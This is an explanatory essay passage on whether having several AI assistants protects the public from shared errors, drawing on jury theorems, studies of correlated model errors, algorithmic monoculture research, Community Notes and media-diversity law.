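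Partisan channels divide the public into a few large groups, but people within each group, such as Fox viewers, still hear the same stories and share many facts. Personalized assistants could leave people with less in common even within their own political group. Other people also have little chance to correct an assistant's private answer. Friends can reply to a false post on a feed, and journalists can report a channel's errors, but a mistaken answer in a chat usually reaches one person, who may have no reason to check it. Grok's public replies on X are an exception, since anyone reading the conversation can dispute them.

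## Does having several different assistants protect the public from shared error?

Having several assistants can protect the public from a shared error, but only if the assistants make different mistakes and people see more than one answer. Someone who gets different answers from two assistants has a reason to check both, a warning that a person or a public relying on one assistant doesn't get. Today's models make many of the same mistakes, and nobody has measured how often people put the same political question to two assistants.

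### The case for variety

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave three reasons to protect unpopular opinions. The opinion may be true. It may be mistaken but contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks. Even if it is entirely wrong, people who never have to answer it forget why they hold their own view. All three reasons depend on people hearing the unpopular opinion.

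The mathematical case dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote between a right and a wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the theorem's two assumptions: each member is right more than half the time, and the members' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

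Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two in 38.4 percent, so the majority is right in 89.6 percent. With five such judges, the majority would be right in 94.2 percent. But if the three always err together, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake, because the same evidence can mislead them all. Suppose that in five cases out of six the evidence is sound and each judge is right 95 percent of the time. In the sixth case a convincing witness lies, and each judge is right only 5 percent of the time. Each judge is right in 80 percent of cases overall, but a majority of three is right in only 82.9 percent. Even a panel of thousands could not pass 83.3 percent, because the lying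 witness would mislead most of its members. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove more generally that, under realistic assumptions, large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible.

Several AI assistants can make the same error if they all find the same false web page, or if many writers repeat a mistake in the training text. Missing data can also cause shared errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider several models that learn from one shared dataset. If the dataset contains no examples of some small group of people, all the models can misjudge that group even though each is accurate overall. Solving this problem requires more data, because additional models trained on the same dataset would lack the same examples.

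### How many independent sources are three models worth?

Forecasting offers a way to measure how much a second or third model adds. Suppose that *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and that any two of them have a correlation of r. Averaging the forecasts reduces the random part of the error by as much as averaging this number of fully independent forecasts would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

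With r = 0, three forecasts count as three. With r = 1, they count as one.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The effective number of independent models is therefore 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is what the formula yields for an unlimited number of models with the same correlation (1 / 0.77), so adding more models of this kind would raise the effective number by only about 0.1.

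Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training. When Spiro removed the 27 percent of questions on which this seemed likely, the mean correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before.

Part of the correlation comes from events that nobody could foresee, rather than from faults that the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An unforeseeable event therefore pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If two people forecast coin tosses by independently picking either 30 or 70 percent at random, their errors have a correlation of 0.86.

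Two other results in the study suggest that the models shared faults. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The combined forecasts of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model's, so many of the events were foreseeable, at least to people who could follow the news while a question was open.

### Have the models' errors reached people?

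Shared errors harm the public only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, comparing Metaculus users' combined forecasts before November with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, a 10-point gap between the models and the users was associated with a shift of only 0.23 points towards the models, which was not significantly different from zero.

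This is weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second set of forecasts could begin as early as two months after ChatGPT's launch, and the three models Spiro tested came out later. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled. By contrast, *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians who saw mistaken suggestions from a model lost 14 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy.

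Spiro also found that the models and the forecasters made similar mistakes before ChatGPT existed. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of events by about 25 percentage points. Across five subject areas, their patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87, though five areas are too few for a firm conclusion. If models learned these errors from human writing, they are a poor check on common human mistakes, even when many of them agree.

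### Matching answers and mismatched ones

Exam questions give a clearer measure of shared error than forecasts, because the right answer already exists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average; picking among the wrong options at random would give 33 percent. On a harder test with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

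Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem to overlap more, which makes a second model less useful for catching the first one's errors.

Agreement between models is some evidence that an answer is right, even when the models share errors. Take two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, an answer they share is right 98 percent of the time. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 15 percent of questions and choose the same wrong option in 60 percent of those cases. A shared answer is then right 89 percent of the time, which is still better than the 80 percent for a single model.

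Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In the second example, the two models give different answers to about 16 percent of questions, and each model is right on only 30 percent of those. Comparing assistants may therefore be more useful for detecting possible errors than for confirming answers. Matching answers add a little confidence, while differing answers are a strong reason to look for other evidence.

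Asking the same model again provides less protection. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer a set of medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, but they were wrong on 100 of those (13.4 percent). On a set of expert-level questions, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether opposition could expose the mistakes. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 answers. When the researchers also gave it documents supporting other options, it changed 14 to 27 percent of its wrong unanimous answers, depending on the test, and only 3 to 6 percent of its right ones. Most of the wrong answers still did not change, and the study covered only small models and multiple-choice questions.

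### How similar is too similar?

Many requests to assistants have no single right answer, and the concern with these is that assistants will offer a narrow range of ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave models from many companies 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

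In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

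Part of the original effect remains, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The rebuttal also corrects the study's best-known example, in which metaphors for time seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent of them and weaving in only 3.3 percent, so the river metaphor was dominant and the many others were rare.

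Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and the models may have learned the image from human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of those they received.

The same problem affects research on right and wrong answers. Models that all pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will match more often than their accuracy alone would predict, even if they haven't influenced each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data using a baseline that included question difficulty. On the four-option test, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted.

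That does not prove that the models are independent, because researchers can judge a question's difficulty only by how many models fail it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. Adding models from other companies showed that OpenAI's models were related. On the harder test, which includes a wider range of models, some excess similarity remained after correcting for difficulty, and it tended to be between models with shared origins.

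The choice of baseline matters less to someone trying to avoid a false belief than to a researcher. The judges with the lying witness would show no excess agreement by Jo and colleagues' stricter standard, because they decide independently once the difficulty of the case is fixed. Yet their majority is still barely better than one judge. The baseline matters more for choosing a remedy. If models fail together because they share training methods, a company that trains its models differently could help, but it probably couldn't if the cause is misleading evidence.

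### When a better shared system leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that relying on a single system can be the wrong choice even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

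A small example shows how the result arises. Three people apply, and one of them is outstanding. A firm's own evaluators recognise that person half the time and otherwise rank all three at random. The algorithm recognises them 70 percent of the time and otherwise also ranks at random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluators |
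|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| **Firm uses its own evaluators** | 40.8% | 45.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0 percent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 45.8 percent if both had kept their own evaluators. If the shared ranking puts that person last, both firms miss them, whereas with separate evaluators the second firm could still hire them after the first had passed them over. The loss is small, and in this example it disappears once the algorithm recognises the best applicant at least 75 percent of the time.

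Later work suggests the danger is more limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by Hedden and Raghavan (2026), accepts that a varied set of algorithms uses more information than a single algorithm of equal quality. But a single system combining them all can do at least as well, if someone can build it. One shared system may also be easier to check for discrimination, because its ranking directly determines who gets hired. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

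The hiring result applies only partly to public knowledge, because readers don't compete for facts the way firms compete for candidates. If the only aim is for as many people as possible to be right, a more accurate shared assistant is better than several less accurate ones. The hiring result is more relevant when a society needs some people to look where others don't, for example when reporters choose which leads to follow.

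*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, describes simulated scientists trying to find out which of two options is better. Each scientist tests the option that currently looks best and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the right conclusion when its members knew less about one another's results. If everyone hears about a run of unlucky early results for the better option, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show it is better. In a less connected community, a few scientists keep testing it.

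Slower communication also means the community takes longer to reach a conclusion. Other researchers later found in simulations that the benefit fades when the problem is easier, for instance when one option is clearly better or each scientist runs larger trials. Zollman's result is therefore a poor reason to keep people from hearing the evidence on a settled question such as vaccine safety. It better supports variety on open questions, where an assistant that told every researcher which approach looked best could end the search for alternatives too soon.

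### Variety without contact

Several assistants don't make the average person better informed if each person listens to only one. Suppose the public divides equally among three assistants, each right 80 percent of the time, and everyone believes their own assistant. The last column uses the judges' pattern of errors from the example of the lying witness.

| | One assistant for everyone | Three assistants, independent errors | Three assistants, correlated errors |
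|---|---|---|---|
| Average person is right | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone is wrong | 20% | 0.8% | 14% |
| Public is divided | 0% | 48% | 14% |
| Majority of the three answers is right | 80% | 89.6% | 82.9% |

Without contact between the groups, the average person is right no more often than with a single assistant. Independent assistants almost eliminate errors that everyone shares, but they divide the public on nearly half of all questions. People get the benefit shown in the last row only if they compare the assistants' answers.

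Division can still help people discover a mistake. If a third of the public has the correct answer, they can challenge the rest, and journalists have a dispute to investigate. When everyone believes the same falsehood, nobody has a reason to check it. But groups that sort themselves by politics may trust only their own assistant, in which case the disagreement doesn't correct their mistakes.

The United States is closest to the first column today because most people who use an assistant use ChatGPT. If many of them moved to competing assistants, the last column would probably describe the country better than the middle one, because models share many errors. The public would then agree somewhat less and be only modestly better protected from shared error.

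### What a single consensus leaves out

A shared picture of the world can have drawbacks that the fragmentation thesis can make easy to overlook. American network television, Matthews's example of a medium that brought people together, had such drawbacks. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things about civil disobedience on television without trouble, because opinion in the country and in the newsrooms had changed. Matthews concludes that the networks drew the public towards a "limited and slanted consensus".

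The three networks relied on the same official sources, so their judgments were not independent. Three assistants with similar training text and rules could have the same weakness, even if their makers were rivals.

Models can also leave out minority views without anyone deciding to exclude them. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) argues that training turns the majority's way of understanding the world into the default. Minority views remain in the training text but seldom shape an answer unless the user asks for them. The paper is a legal essay and does not measure this effect. It probably goes too far in treating the default as irreversible, since later training can greatly change the opinions a model expresses. But it identifies a loss that accuracy scores would miss, because a model can answer every factual question correctly and still describe an issue only in the majority's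 terms.

### Ways to show more than one answer

Showing several models' answers side by side is the most direct way to give people both variety and contact, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the Lenz fact-checks, such a display would have revealed the low confidence ratings that signalled disagreement. On X, readers can sometimes see that Grok and Perplexity disagree about a post. But nobody seems to have tested whether reading several answers to a question gives people more accurate beliefs than reading one.

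Readers of such a display may pick the answer they already prefer, and they may trust the answers too much when they match. In the obesity study, for example, all 11 models endorsed a statement that about a quarter of the experts rejected. Highlighting where the answers differ and linking to the evidence for each would make better use of several models than counting how many agree.

A *panel* combines several models' answers into one. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about combined systems supports this in theory, but the gain depends on how different the members' errors are. With the correlations in Spiro's study, three models are little better than one. Letting the members see one another's answers can reduce their independence further. In the medical system that Wang and colleagues studied, later rounds showed the model its earlier answers and encouraged it to converge. The final answer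 was wrong 13 percent of the time when all eight answers matched immediately, and 58 percent of the time when the process ended in the fourth round. Harder questions took longer, so discussion may not have caused the errors, but agreement reached after several rounds did not indicate accuracy.

Using one model to judge the others has a similar flaw. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it makes the same mistake. A panel would also create a new monoculture if everyone used the same panel. A user who saw only the panel's final answer would not be warned that its members had disagreed.

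In *Overton pluralism*, a single response sets out the range of reasonable answers, so it reaches people who would never consult a second assistant. Leung and Urminsky's experiment on ageing suggests that broader answers can change beliefs without seeming less useful. The method requires a model that can produce this range. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded requests to ask for less predictable metaphors, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent at best, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

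Someone must also decide which answers count as reasonable. If the range is too wide, a response may present the claim that vaccines cause autism as one side of an unsettled debate. A range that is too narrow repeats the television networks' mistake. A list of views can also leave out how many people hold each one, which is a weakness of the models' explanations in VALUEPRISM. Where surveys of experts exist, an assistant could report what share of them holds each view.

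X's Community Notes uses cross-party rating to decide which notes to show publicly. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) explains that a note appears only if users who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. As in the formula for effective numbers, agreement means more when it comes from people whose errors usually differ. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that posts with a visible note received fewer reposts and likes. An assistant company could use similar ratings to find answers on contested questions that people on both sides consider fair.

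The main weakness of this approach is that it covers little. According to CJR, well over three-quarters of the notes that people and AI programs wrote in the two months after September 2025 had no rating yet. Unapproved notes can also do harm. An AI program drafted a note wrongly saying that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The note never passed the vote, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Raters from both parties can also make the same mistake, and private conversations with an assistant have no raters.

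Media law has tried to guarantee variety in two ways. The US fairness doctrine, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1969, required each broadcaster to present contrasting views on important public matters. The European Court of Human Rights looked at the media as a whole in *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), and held that democracy needs "diversity of overall programme content". For AI, the first approach would require every assistant to cover several sides, while the second would require a market with different assistants but would not ensure that anyone compared them.

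Abiri and Towfigh doubt that either approach can work for AI, because media law regulates editorial decisions and a model has no editor. They would regulate training instead, including the choice of data. But companies make editorial decisions when they write a model's standing instructions, as the overnight changes to Grok showed, and a law could regulate those decisions.

Deciding who would define balance is harder. One side's vocabulary can easily become the test of bias, as the dispute over the US government's neutrality rules for the models it buys shows. Requiring developers to publish their assistants' standing instructions would not require officials to judge any opinion, but it would only expose a slant, and users would have to correct for it themselves.
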